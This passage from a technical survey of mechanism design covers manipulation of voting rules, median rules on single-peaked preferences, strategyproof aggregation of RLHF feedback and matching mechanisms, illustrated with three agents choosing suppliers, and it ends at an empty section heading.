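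The Borda figure follows from counting points. Suppose a lie makes X win instead of Y, which the agent likes less. The honest report already gives X at least one point more than Y, and no report can give X more than m − 1 points more. The lie therefore gains X at most m − 2 points on Y, so X trailed Y by at most m − 2 points under the honest report. Each added copy of the honest report gains X at least one point on every option the agent likes less than X. None of these options started ahead of Y, because Y won, so X has caught up with all of them after m − 2 copies.

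Under plurality, extra honest votes may go to an option with no other support. Suppose ten agents vote for B, ten vote for C, and one agent ranks A, B, C. This agent can make B win by voting for B. If it votes honestly for A instead, A needs ten more copies of that vote to overtake B and C.

Berker and colleagues prove that either Borda or plurality always has the lowest leverage of any rule that gives fixed points for each place in a ranking. With m options and n agents, Borda is better if m − 2 is less than (n − 1)/2, and otherwise plurality is at least as good. For example, with ten options and five agents, an agent would need up to eight honest copies under Borda but only two under plurality. If a rule gives the top two places the same points, its leverage is infinite, because no number of honest copies can separate an agent's two favourites, while a lie that moves one of them to the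 bottom can.

### Why following the majority raises leverage

Under plurality, instant runoff and maximin, if more than half of the agents submit the same ranking, its first option wins. Under Borda, that option can lose. For example, if three agents report A, B, C and two report B, C, A, then B beats A by seven points to six.

Berker and colleagues show that this difference matters when all agents can choose between lying and adding honest votes. Suppose each agent may submit either one false report or k + 1 copies of its honest one. Under Borda, setting k to m − 2 makes honesty a dominant strategy. The bound on Borda's leverage doesn't depend on n, so it holds however many copies the other agents add.

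Under a rule that follows majorities, no k is large enough. Suppose Cost ranks A, B, C, Security ranks B, C, A and Speed ranks C, A, B. If all three are honest, each ranking appears k + 1 times. Say C wins, which is Cost's last choice. Cost could give up its copies and submit Security's ranking once. That ranking would then appear k + 2 times and Speed's k + 1 times, so a majority would rank B first and B would win, which Cost prefers. If A or B wins under honest reports instead, the agent that ranks the winner last can gain in the same way.

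Replacing the single agents in the same cycle with larger groups shows that, when n is odd, every anonymous rule that follows majorities in this sense has leverage of at least (n − 1)/2. This includes every anonymous rule that elects an option that beats each of the others in a one-on-one majority vote whenever such an option exists. A designer who wants low leverage in a large group therefore has to accept that a majority will sometimes lose.

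### A lower limit for every rule

Borda's figure is the best that any anonymous and onto rule can guarantee for groups of every size. Berker and colleagues prove that if such a rule's leverage never exceeds some number K, however many agents take part, then K is at least m − 2. With three options, K is at least 1, so the rule isn't strategyproof, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem already implies. With more options, the new theorem is stronger. If there are ten, no such rule can guarantee groups of every size that seven or more extra honest votes will always match a lie.

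The proof first extends the rule to profiles with fractional numbers of agents and finds a profile where all m options are on the verge of winning. It then arranges the options in a circle and pairs each with the next, so 1 is paired with 2, 2 with 3, and so on up to m with 1. Near this profile, every ranking pushes the result towards one member of each pair, and the proof shows that, with suitable weights, these pushes cancel out around the circle.

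An agent that ranks the options 1, 2, …, m pushes forwards on m − 1 pairs and backwards only on the pair m and 1. The limit on leverage means that each forward push has at least 1/(K + 1) of the strength of the strongest push any report could exert on that pair. Because the numbering can start anywhere, we can choose the pair m and 1 to be the one whose strongest possible push is smallest. The m − 1 forward pushes, each at least 1/(K + 1) of that strength, must then balance one backward push of at most that strength, so K + 1 must be at least m − 1. Borda meets this bound exactly, since an honest report separates neighbouring options by one point and the first from the last by m − 1 points.

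Both conditions on the rule are necessary. A dictatorship has leverage 0 but isn't anonymous. A rule that runs Borda on three fixed options and ignores the rest has leverage 1 however many options there are, but it isn't onto. The theorem also doesn't cover rules whose leverage grows with the size of the group. Plurality is one such rule, which is why it can beat Borda in small groups with many options. Nobody knows whether some rule's leverage grows more slowly than n, for instance as √n.

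### Two verdicts on Borda

Borda has the lowest leverage that any anonymous, onto rule can guarantee for all group sizes, yet it has the most manipulable profiles in the supplier count. It was also among the easiest methods for Holliday and colleagues' neural networks to exploit. Berker and colleagues acknowledge that several frequency studies rate Borda as more manipulable than other rules, but explain that counting manipulable profiles doesn't measure what an agent could have gained at those profiles by having more votes.

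The election with 21 agents shows how both verdicts can be right. The manipulator tells the same lie under both rules and gets the same improvement, from D to C. Leverage is much lower under Borda only because two honest votes would have the same effect there. Leverage doesn't measure how much the agent gains by lying, how often it gets the chance or how easily it can find the right lie.

So leverage is most useful when agents can choose between lying and adding honest weight. Berker and colleagues mention shareholders who can buy more shares and communities that can bring more of their members to the polls. If finding a good lie takes a lot of research into other people's votes, members of a large group using Borda may do better to recruit a few like-minded voters. Under instant runoff, the same research could help them more than all the recruits they could realistically find. Leverage also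 suits a designer who doesn't know what the agents' preferences will be, since it covers every profile.

Frequency and ease of discovery matter more when each agent has exactly one vote and lying takes little effort. An agent that gains by lying still has reason to lie even if an extra vote, which it can't have, would have worked as well. In the supplier example, Cost, Security and Speed each submit one report, and a program that knows the others' objectives can try all six rankings at once. At their true rankings, some agent gains by lying under Borda and under plurality, but none does under instant runoff. Borda's low leverage would therefore be a poor reason for this company to choose it, unless the agents could also get extra votes by creating copies of themselves.

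## Limiting the objectives agents may have

In the supplier example, no agent could manipulate instant runoff at any of the 64 profiles in which nobody truly ranks B last. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that agents may have any ranking. If a designer knows that some rankings cannot occur, a strategyproof and onto rule with no dictator may exist. Agents that care only about their own share, or that must pay for what they get, also have restricted preferences, but the best-known restriction concerns options that lie on a line.

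### Single-peaked rankings

Tax rates and thermostat settings have a natural order from low to high. An agent's ranking of such options is *single-peaked* if they get steadily worse for the agent the further they are from its favourite in either direction. The economist Duncan Black introduced the idea in 1948. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20%. It would be surprising if this politician preferred 70% to 40%. But the politician could reasonably rank 10% and 40% in either order, since they lie on opposite sides of the peak.

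Equivalently, a ranking is single-peaked if, for every three options on the line, the agent never ranks the middle one below both of the others. On the line A, B, C, this means that nobody ranks B last, which leaves four of the six possible rankings. Cost (A, B, C), Security (B, A, C) and Speed (C, B, A) all meet this condition.

Single-peakedness becomes a much stronger assumption as the number of options grows. An agent must rank one end of the line last, one end of what remains next-to-last, and so on, so m options allow only 2^(m−1) single-peaked rankings. With ten options, that is 512 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings.

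### Why the median is strategyproof

Suppose each agent names its favourite, and the company orders the names along the line and picks the middle one. In the supplier example the names are A, B and C, so B wins. This *median rule* is strategyproof for any odd number of agents with single-peaked rankings.

To see why, call the median M. An agent whose favourite is M already has what it wants. If an agent's favourite lies to the left of M, naming M or anything to the left of it doesn't change the median. Naming something to the right of M either leaves the median where it is or moves it further from the agent's favourite, which the agent likes less. The same argument works for an agent whose favourite lies to the right of M.

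For example, Cost gets B if it names A or B, and C if it names C. Moving C above B, as it did in its false report under Borda, has no effect here because the median rule uses only first choices.

The median also beats every other option in a majority vote. The middle agent and everyone to the right prefer it to any option on its left, and the reverse holds for options on its right. Elkind and colleagues show that choosing the majority winner is strategyproof on any domain where one always exists. If X beats Y and an agent prefers Y, that agent already counts towards Y's support, so a false report cannot make Y beat X. In general, a false report might create a cycle, and the company would then need another way to choose. Cycles cannot occur when the number of agents is odd and every report is single-peaked on a fixed line.

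With three agents and three suppliers, instant runoff always picks the median on this domain, so nobody could manipulate it. With more agents, it may pick a different supplier. Suppose two agents rank A, B, C, one ranks B, A, C and two rank C, B, A. Instant runoff eliminates B, and A then wins by three votes to two. If one of the agents who prefer C puts B first instead, C is eliminated and B wins, which that agent prefers to A. The median rule picks B when everyone reports truthfully.

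### Moulin's fixed votes

*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) describes a family of rules that includes the median. The designer adds n − 1 fixed votes to the n agents' reports and takes the median of all 2n − 1 votes. This total is always odd, so there is a single middle vote even when the number of agents is even. The proof above still applies, because a fixed vote is a report that never changes.

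Moulin proved that, on a fixed line, these are the only rules that are strategyproof, anonymous and *Pareto-optimal*. A Pareto-optimal rule never chooses an option when there is another that everybody prefers. With three agents and three suppliers, there are six such rules.

| Fixed votes | A wins if | C wins if | Winner in the supplier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | at least one agent names it | all three name it | A |
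| A, B | at least two name it | all three name it | B |
| A, C | at least two name it | at least two name it | B |
| B, B | all three name it | all three name it | B |
| B, C | all three name it | at least two name it | B |
| C, C | all three name it | at least one names it | C |

A designer can find the right fixed votes by deciding what should happen when the agents split between the two ends of the line, A and C. The outcome chosen for when two agents name A and one names C is one fixed vote, and the outcome chosen for when one names A and two name C is the other. These two choices determine the outcome in every other case.

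Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proves versions of Moulin's results for any set of options on a line. If a rule need not be Pareto-optimal, the designer may add n + 1 fixed votes instead. For instance, four fixed votes for B make B win whatever the three agents report. If the rule need not be anonymous either, the designer chooses a separate setting for every group of agents, 2^n in all. One such rule selects A or C only if Security and at least one other agent name that supplier, and otherwise selects B.

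Fixed votes are especially useful when the options are amounts. Suppose three agents decide what share of a budget a project should get, and their ideal shares are 0%, 0% and 100%. The ordinary median gives the project nothing. Adding fixed votes at 33⅓% and 66⅔% raises the median to 33⅓%, which matches the share of agents who want the project funded. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) cites a proof that the median with evenly spaced fixed votes is the only rule for this problem that is strategyproof, anonymous, continuous and proportional.

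The average would also be 33⅓% here, but agents can manipulate an average. If the third agent's ideal were 50%, the average would be about 17%, and the agent could raise it to 33⅓% by reporting 100%. With the fixed votes, the agent gets 33⅓% by reporting its true ideal of 50%.

Medians also work when the agents, rather than the options, form a line. In a *single-crossing* profile, we can order the agents so that, for any two options, everyone who prefers one comes before everyone who prefers the other. This is plausible if agents differ mainly in one respect, such as how much they care about speed compared with price. Cost, Security and Speed, in that order, also meet this condition. *Strategic voting on single-crossing domains* (Saporiti, 2007) shows that the anonymous and strategyproof rules that respect unanimous choices are then exactly the medians with every fixed vote at an end of the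 line. For three agents, these rules pick the leftmost, middle or rightmost favourite.

### Decisions with several parts

Suppose the agents must also agree on a delivery time and a contract length. Cost's ideal is 10 days and 5 years, Security's is 7 days and 2 years, and Speed's is 2 days and 3 years. Taking the median of each term separately gives 7 days and 3 years, a contract that no agent proposed.

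This method is strategyproof if moving one term closer to an agent's ideal always benefits that agent, whatever the other terms are. A false report can then only leave each term unchanged or push it further from the agent's ideal. The condition includes *separability*, which means that an agent's preferences about one term don't depend on the others.

Without separability, an agent may gain by lying. Suppose the company votes on whether to buy a monitoring system and whether to buy a repair service, and Cost considers each a waste of money without the other. Cost ranks buying both first, then neither, then monitoring alone, then repairs alone. Security wants only monitoring, and Speed wants neither. If all three vote honestly, the company buys monitoring alone. If Cost votes against monitoring, the company buys neither, which Cost prefers.

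The method also fails when some combinations are impossible. Suppose the company can afford only two of three extras. Cost wants insurance and express delivery, Security wants insurance and monitoring, and Speed wants express delivery and monitoring. Each extra gets two of the three votes, so all three win, which is more than the company can afford. Suppose it then drops monitoring. If Security cares more about monitoring than insurance, it can gain by voting for monitoring alone. Insurance then loses, and the company buys express delivery and monitoring.

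### When an agent doesn't fit the assumption

Suppose Speed actually ranks the suppliers C, A, B, perhaps because B often misses its deadlines. If all agents are honest, the median is still B, which is now Speed's last choice. If Speed names A instead of C, A becomes the median and Speed gets its second choice.

Cost and Security still have no reason to lie. The proof uses only the preferences of the agent considering a misreport, so one agent outside the domain doesn't weaken the guarantee for the others. That agent can also do only limited damage, because the median of three reports is always between the other two agents' reports or equal to one of them. In larger groups, a single agent can move the result only between the two middle reports of the rest, although an agent that could enter copies of itself could move it further.

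If the company knows in advance that Speed might have any ranking, it can still use a strategyproof rule that gives Speed some influence. The company asks Speed only whether it prefers A or B, and takes the median of that answer and the favourites of Cost and Security. Speed's answer matters only if exactly one of the other two names A. It then determines whether A or B wins, so Speed has no reason to lie. All three suppliers can win, and there is no dictator.

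A designer can sometimes predict that certain agents will have a worst point on the line instead of a best one. For example, some residents might want a new facility close to their homes, while others want it as far away as possible. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) studies domains that include both kinds of preference.

### Checking the assumption

The designer has to fix the line before seeing the reports, because otherwise an agent could gain by changing it. Suppose the company instead puts in the middle the supplier that nobody ranks last, choosing the earlier letter if there are two. The middle supplier wins unless all three agents rank the same other supplier first. Suppose Cost and Speed both rank A, B, C, and Security ranks B, A, C. Nobody ranks A or B last, so the company puts A in the middle and A wins. If Security instead reports B, C,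 A, then B is the only supplier that nobody ranks last, so B moves to the middle and Security gets its first choice.

The company needs complete rankings to test whether they are single-peaked, even though the median rule uses only favourites. A quick check is to count the different options that agents rank last. Only the two ends of a line can come last, so if agents rank three or more different options last, the profile isn't single-peaked on any line. Elkind and colleagues describe an algorithm that fully tests for single-peakedness in time proportional to the size of the profile.

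A small group can easily pass the test by chance. Of the 216 possible profiles in the supplier example, 168 are single-peaked on some line, so random rankings would pass 78% of the time. Only 64 are single-peaked on the line A, B, C, which is another reason to fix the line first.

Agents can also hide rankings that don't fit, so it is better to collect rankings from past choices or from a trial in which the reports don't affect decisions. The company should consider whether an agent has a reason to rank the middle option last. B may lie between A and C in price and delivery time, but if it has the worst security record, Security may well rank it last.

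### Training a model on feedback from several evaluators

Many AI companies use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) to shape how a language model behaves. Usually, human evaluators compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a *reward model* that scores responses based on these comparisons. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. When evaluators disagree, this process has to combine their preferences, and an evaluator who wants to influence the result may have a reason to give false feedback.

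*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with ratings from 0 to 10. One evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3, and two others give it a 6. If the first evaluator is honest, the average is 5, but by reporting 0 they can lower it to 4. The median is 6 either way. The median is strategyproof as long as each evaluator only wants the final rating to be as close as possible to the rating they think is right.

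*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard training on pairwise comparisons would produce a reward model that ranks responses by their Borda scores, if the model had unlimited data and complete freedom to score each response. Suppose A, B and C are responses to a prompt, and Cost, Security and Speed each compare every pair. A response's Borda score is then the number of comparisons it wins, so Cost can still remove B's lead with its usual lie that it prefers C to B.

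*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests using rules that are less manipulable than Borda, such as those that always choose a majority winner if there is one. Copeland's rule does this, and Halpern and colleagues point out that developers get a version of it when they replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice. But Cost's false label works just as well under Copeland's rule, because it creates a cycle in which each response beats one other, so B again loses its lead.

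### What strategyproof training costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies evaluators who want to influence the trained model. It describes each response by a list of numerical features and assumes that an evaluator values the response by a weighted sum of these features. An evaluator can lie by labelling comparisons using weights other than their own.

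In one example, response P scores 0.5 on both of two features, while response Q scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. Evaluator 1 cares only about the first feature and evaluator 2 only about the second. The training method estimates the evaluators' weights and picks the response with the highest total value.

| Weights evaluator 1 reports | Total for P | Total for Q | Chosen | True value to evaluator 1 |
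|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (honest) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | P | 0.5 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | Q | 0.75 |

Evaluator 1 gets the response they prefer by pretending to dislike the second feature. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie can also work against a method that maximises the value to the worst-off evaluator.

They also prove that one strategic evaluator can destroy almost all the value that training would otherwise produce. Suppose ten evaluators each get 0.99 from P and nothing from Q, and an eleventh gets nothing from P and 1 from Q. Q also scores 9.95 on a feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh evaluator claims to care only about this feature, with a weight of 1, Q's total appears to be 9.95, compared with 9.9 for P. The method picks Q, and the true total falls from 9.9 to 1.

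This attack works because the eleventh evaluator can report ten times the weight of each of the others. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size would make the attack much weaker, but evaluator 1's lie in the table would still succeed.

No training method can be strategyproof in general without giving up a lot of value. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this by turning voting problems into training problems. They take a single prompt with one response for each option, and suppose that each evaluator values their favourite at 1, their second choice at almost 1 and the rest at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof decision rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that this rule either has a dictator or can choose at most two of the responses.

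Suppose the method always picks the favorite of one of the k evaluators, the dictator, who ranks X first and Y second, while everyone else ranks Y first and X last. The method picks X, which has a total value of about 1, although Y would give almost k. If the method can only ever choose one of two responses, everyone might rank two others at the top, and the result would be worth almost nothing. So in the worst case a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, and the average value per evaluator falls short by at least (k − 1)/k. With ten evaluators, the method may lose nine tenths of the value. More data doesn't help, because the result holds even when the method has the exact reported preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the result to randomized methods.

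Typical losses may be much smaller than in the worst case, where the limit is one-third of the best total. If we treat the values in the supplier example as comparable, B has the highest total, 18. A dictatorship by Security would also pick B. One by Cost would get 15, and one by Speed would get 9, half of the best total.

### A median method for feedback

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by restricting the problem. Their method estimates each evaluator's weights, with a range of uncertainty, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the *policy* (the model's way of responding) that does best when the medians take their least favourable values within those ranges.

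If a policy can produce every combination of feature levels within fixed limits, and the weights are known exactly, the best policy sets each feature to its maximum when its median weight is positive and to its minimum when that weight is negative. The method is therefore a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature, and an agent gains nothing by exaggerating a weight.

The method is only approximately strategyproof because it estimates the weights from a limited number of noisy comparisons. With d features and n comparisons per evaluator, the most an evaluator can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so quadrupling the comparisons halves this limit. The comparisons must also provide information about every policy that a lie could bring about, whereas ordinary guarantees for this kind of training require information only about the best policy.

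The assumption about feature levels is probably the hardest to satisfy. A response usually can't be both as short and as thorough as possible. If the method has to choose between P and Q from the earlier example, three evaluators with known weights are enough to make it fail.

| | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Value of P | Value of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
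| Evaluator 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Evaluator 3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Median, all honest | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Median if evaluator 1 reports 2 for feature 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.05 |

Honest reports lead to P. Evaluator 1 prefers Q and gets it by exaggerating, even though the method uses medians. With only two responses, a simple majority vote would be strategyproof and would choose P.

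The welfare guarantee is also weak because it relies on the median weight approaching the average as the number of evaluators grows. This happens if weights are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. If two thirds of evaluators give a feature a weight of −0.1 and one third give it a weight of 1, the average is positive and the median is negative, however many evaluators there are. The method would then minimise a feature that adds to total welfare.

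Even under favourable conditions, the method needs a lot of data. With k evaluators and n comparisons from each, part of the bound on lost welfare is proportional to k√(d/n), so doubling the number of evaluators requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep that part from growing. Making the method strategyproof also doesn't ensure that the evaluators are attentive or representative. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that they represent the population the model should serve. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that evaluators may be inattentive, or that a platform's hiring process may determine who takes part.

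### Voting on each query

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that values are weighted sums of features, but it treats the model's job as a large set of queries, each with two possible responses. Evaluators vote on every query, and more votes for a response never make the model less likely to choose it. An evaluator's total value is the sum of what they get from each query, and their vote on one query doesn't affect the others, so they do best by voting for the response they prefer on each query.

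This avoids the problem of impossible combinations. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for any set of answers to the queries, a single model can match the effect of those answers on every evaluator's welfare, either exactly or as closely as we like.

They also prove that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof if evaluators label without errors and the model faces the same queries in use as in training. The model's behaviour then reflects the share of evaluators who prefer each response, so a false label only gives more weight to a response the evaluator likes less. In the earlier example, by contrast, Cost's lie about B and C works when training selects the single highest-scoring response out of three, because the lie takes the lead away from a rival to A.

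Voting on queries ignores how strongly people feel. One strategyproof method that Wojtowicz and colleagues consider is to give the answer a randomly chosen evaluator would give. In the worst case, this achieves almost none of the best possible welfare, because most evaluators may slightly prefer one answer while a few care a great deal about the other. When the researchers tested the method on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses (the last from 2,387 people), it lost only a limited fraction of the best welfare. These results depend on the chosen features capturing what people care about, and the researchers left measuring that to future work.

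Treating all evaluators equally reduces accuracy when some are more accurate than others. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers a platform that collects feedback from workers over many rounds. One common scheme gives more weight to workers whose past feedback had smaller errors, but a worker with a strong preference can gain weight by exaggerating. Taking the median removes this incentive, but it doesn't give more weight to workers who have been accurate. Even if one worker is always right, the median's total error can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the paper proposes a different truthful mechanism.

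## Dividing tasks and resources among agents

In the supplier example, all three agents have to accept the same supplier. Suppose instead that each agent runs its own project and needs its own supplier, and that each supplier can take only one project. With the rankings used so far, Cost gets A, Security gets B, Speed gets C, and no agent can gain by lying. Two agents can still compete for the same supplier, but strategyproof rules for this kind of problem can give every agent some influence.

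### Why the theorem does not apply

A result is now an *assignment*, which specifies the supplier each agent gets. Three agents and three suppliers allow six assignments, which meets the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem's requirement of at least three results. The theorem also requires that agents may rank the results in any order, and this condition fails when agents care only about their own supplier. Cost, for example, is then indifferent between the two assignments that give it A, and likewise for B and C. Six results can be ranked in 4,683 ways when ties are allowed, but only six of those rankings are possible for Cost, one for each strict ranking of the suppliers.

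As with single-peaked preferences, the restricted domain allows good rules. Once Cost has its supplier, the rule can let Security and Speed decide the rest, and Cost has no reason to interfere.

In the rest of this section, Speed ranks A, B, C, so it competes with Cost for A. Each supplier also has a priority order over the agents, which may reflect the supplier's own preferences or the company's policy.

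| Agent | Ranking | Supplier | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A, B, C | A | Security, Speed, Cost |
| Security | B, A, C | B | Cost, Security, Speed |
| Speed | A, B, C | C | Security, Cost, Speed |

### Serial dictatorship

The simplest rule, *serial dictatorship*, ignores the priorities. The agents choose in a fixed order, and each takes its favourite among the remaining suppliers. If the order is Cost, Security, Speed, Cost takes A, Security takes B and Speed gets C. An agent's report can't change its place in the order or which suppliers are left when its turn comes, so the agent does best by reporting honestly. *The Economics of Matching* (Roth, 1982) uses a procedure of this kind to show that a rule can be both strategyproof and Pareto-optimal.

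Cost is still a dictator in the weaker sense used earlier for rankings with ties, because the result is always one of Cost's favourites. But Cost controls only one supplier. The rule is less fair to the last agent in the order, and a company can make it fairer by drawing the order at random.

The guarantee fails if agents care about each other's shares. Suppose Cost chooses first and wants A, but wants even more to keep Security from working with B. Cost should take B if Security would otherwise choose it, but should take A if Security would choose C. Cost therefore has to predict Security's choice. This situation could easily arise when the agents belong to rival firms.

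### Top trading cycles

The mathematician David Gale devised *top trading cycles* for people who own houses and want to exchange them without money. The version below uses priorities instead of ownership.

1. Draw an arrow from each agent to its favourite remaining supplier, and from each supplier to the remaining agent with the highest priority there.
2. Find a loop. There must be one, because anyone who keeps following the arrows eventually returns to a point already visited. Every agent in the loop gets the supplier it points to, and these agents and suppliers leave.
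3. Repeat until every agent has a supplier.

Here the arrows form a cycle from Cost to A to Security to B and back to Cost, so Cost gets A and Security gets B. In effect, Security trades its priority at A for Cost's priority at B. Speed gets C in the next round.

To see why this rule is strategyproof, suppose an honest agent gets its supplier in round three. The suppliers that left in the first two rounds belonged to loops that didn't include this agent and would have formed whatever it reported. The agent can't get one of those suppliers by pointing at it, because the arrows from there never lead back to the agent. Reporting honestly already gets it the best of the other suppliers.

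Nobody is a dictator under these priorities, even in the weaker sense. Security can always get A but loses B if Cost wants it, and Cost loses A if Security wants it.

### Deferred acceptance

Speed could object to this result because it prefers A to C, and A gives Speed priority over Cost, which was assigned A. If suppliers can choose their customers, A and Speed would both rather sign with each other. An assignment is *stable* if no agent and supplier would both prefer each other to what they have. (This assumes that everyone prefers any partner to none.) Stability matters most when participants are free to ignore the protocol's result.

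In 1962, Gale and the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published *deferred acceptance*, which always produces a stable assignment. In each round, every agent without a supplier applies to its favourite supplier that hasn't rejected it. Each supplier compares its new applicants with any it already holds, provisionally keeps the one with the highest priority, and rejects the rest.

| Round | Applications | Rejected | Provisional assignment |
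|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cost to A, Security to B, Speed to A | Cost | Speed A, Security B |
| 2 | Cost to B | Security | Speed A, Cost B |
| 3 | Security to A | Speed | Security A, Cost B |
| 4 | Speed to B | Speed | Security A, Cost B |
| 5 | Speed to C | Nobody | Security A, Cost B, Speed C |

Manea (2016), in *Matching Theory*, gives a short proof of stability. If an agent prefers some supplier to its own, it has already applied there, and the supplier rejected it for an applicant with higher priority. Suppliers only replace an applicant with one of higher priority, so this supplier still would not accept the agent.

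Cost and Security would both prefer to swap suppliers, but this is the only stable assignment for these rankings and priorities. So no rule can always be both stable and Pareto-optimal for the agents.

Roth proved that no applicant can gain by lying under deferred acceptance. Cost gets B when it is honest, so it cannot get anything it prefers to B by lying.

1. Suppose a lie gets Cost a supplier at least as good as B. Roth shows that Cost could get the same supplier by simply putting it first, so we need to consider only lies of this kind.
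2. Such a lie leaves no other agent worse off. For an agent to be the first to lose its old supplier, somebody would have to apply there who hadn't done so before. An honest agent makes new applications only after losing its own old supplier, and Cost applies only to a supplier it would also have tried when honest.
3. Speed therefore still gets C, because either of the others would be worse off with it. Since Speed is honest, A must have rejected it, and A does this only for Security. So Security gets A.
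4. Security prefers B, so B must have rejected it, and B does this only for Cost. So Cost gets B, just as it did by being honest.

### The Boston rule

Boston's public schools once assigned pupils by a similar procedure in which every acceptance was final. Under this *Boston rule*, Cost and Speed both apply to A in the first round. A accepts Speed, and B accepts Security. Cost's second choice, B, is now taken, so Cost gets C.

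Cost can do better by putting B first. It then gets B, its second choice, instead of its last choice, because it has priority over Security. Security gets C, since Speed has already taken A.

| Rule | Cost gets | Security gets | Speed gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship in the order Cost, Security, Speed | A | B | C |
| Top trading cycles | A | B | C |
| Deferred acceptance | B | A | C |
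| Boston rule, all honest | C | B | A |
| Boston rule, Cost puts B first | B | C | A |

Security could anticipate Cost's lie and rank A first, since Security has the highest priority there. This would produce the same assignment as deferred acceptance, but only if both agents guessed correctly about each other.

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, explain the difference between the two rules by what happens after a rejection. Under deferred acceptance, a rejected applicant's chances at its next choice are unharmed. Under the Boston rule, places elsewhere may fill while the applicant is trying for its first choice. This difference was a key argument for replacing the rule in Boston.

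### When both sides have preferences

Deferred acceptance is strategyproof only for the side that applies, so a supplier can gain by lying. Suppose B's priority order is Speed, Security, Cost, and everything else stays the same. If everyone is honest, A gets Speed, its second choice. If A instead reports the order Security, Cost, Speed, it rejects Speed in the first round. Speed then applies to B, which rejects Security in its favor. Security then applies to A, so A gets its first choice.

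Roth used a case with this structure to prove that no stable rule is strategyproof for both sides. Two assignments are stable under the true preferences, and a stable rule must choose one of them.

| If the rule chooses | This participant can lie | By reporting | And gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost C, Security B, Speed A | Supplier A | Security, Cost, Speed | Security instead of Speed |
| Cost C, Security A, Speed B | Agent Security | B, C, A | B instead of A |

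Each lie makes the other assignment the only stable one, so the rule has to switch to it.

The side that receives applications never has a reason to misreport its first choice, and supplier A's lie is consistent with this because it keeps Security at the top. Roth suggests that a designer let individuals apply to institutions, because outsiders can more easily check an institution's criteria. If the company sets the priorities by a published policy, the suppliers have nothing to misreport.

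Letting the suppliers apply instead would make honesty a dominant strategy for them only if each takes one project. *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem* (Roth, 1985) shows that no stable procedure makes honesty a dominant strategy for colleges, which admit several students each. The same problem would arise with computing clusters that each accept several jobs.

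### When only serial dictatorships remain

Top trading cycles and deferred acceptance give agents different priorities at different suppliers. If a designer has no basis for such differences, for instance when dividing time slots on identical machines, the rule should be neutral between the goods. A designer may also want a *nonbossy* rule, under which no agent can change what others get without changing its own share. Svensson (1999), in *Strategy-proof allocation of indivisible goods*, proved that the only strategyproof, neutral and nonbossy rules are serial dictatorships.

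Top trading cycles is nonbossy but not neutral, and deferred acceptance is neither. In the example, Speed still gets C under deferred acceptance if it ranks C first, but doing so lets Cost have A and Security have B. If all suppliers use the same priority order, both rules give the same result as serial dictatorship in that order.

Svensson shows that if each agent instead starts out owning one good, only one rule is strategyproof and Pareto-optimal and never leaves an agent worse off than it started. That rule is the original form of top trading cycles, in which each good points to its owner.

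The choice of rules narrows again when agents can receive several goods whose values depend on one another. *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Assignments* shows that strategyproof, nonbossy and Pareto-optimal rules must then let the agents choose one after another, and describes this as a Gibbard–Satterthwaite-type result. The first agent may therefore take everything it wants.

A designer can limit this by giving each agent a quota. Babaioff and Manaker Morag (2024), in *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency*, study rules under which each agent in turn picks a set number of goods. These rules are strategyproof, nonbossy and neutral, but they can leave beneficial trades unmade. Suppose Cost and Security each pick two of four time slots, and Cost picks both of its slots first.

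| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Cost | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Value to Security | 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Cost takes slots 1 and 2, worth 11 to it, and Security gets slots 3 and 4, worth 4 to it. If Cost then traded slot 2 for slots 3 and 4, its total would rise to 14 and Security's to 10.

Agents can manipulate alternating picks, though the method may look fairer. If Cost first picks slot 1, its favourite, Security takes slot 2 and Cost ends up with a total of 10. If Cost first picks slot 2, Security takes slot 3 or 4, and Cost can still get slot 1, for a total of 11.

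### Do language models report honestly?

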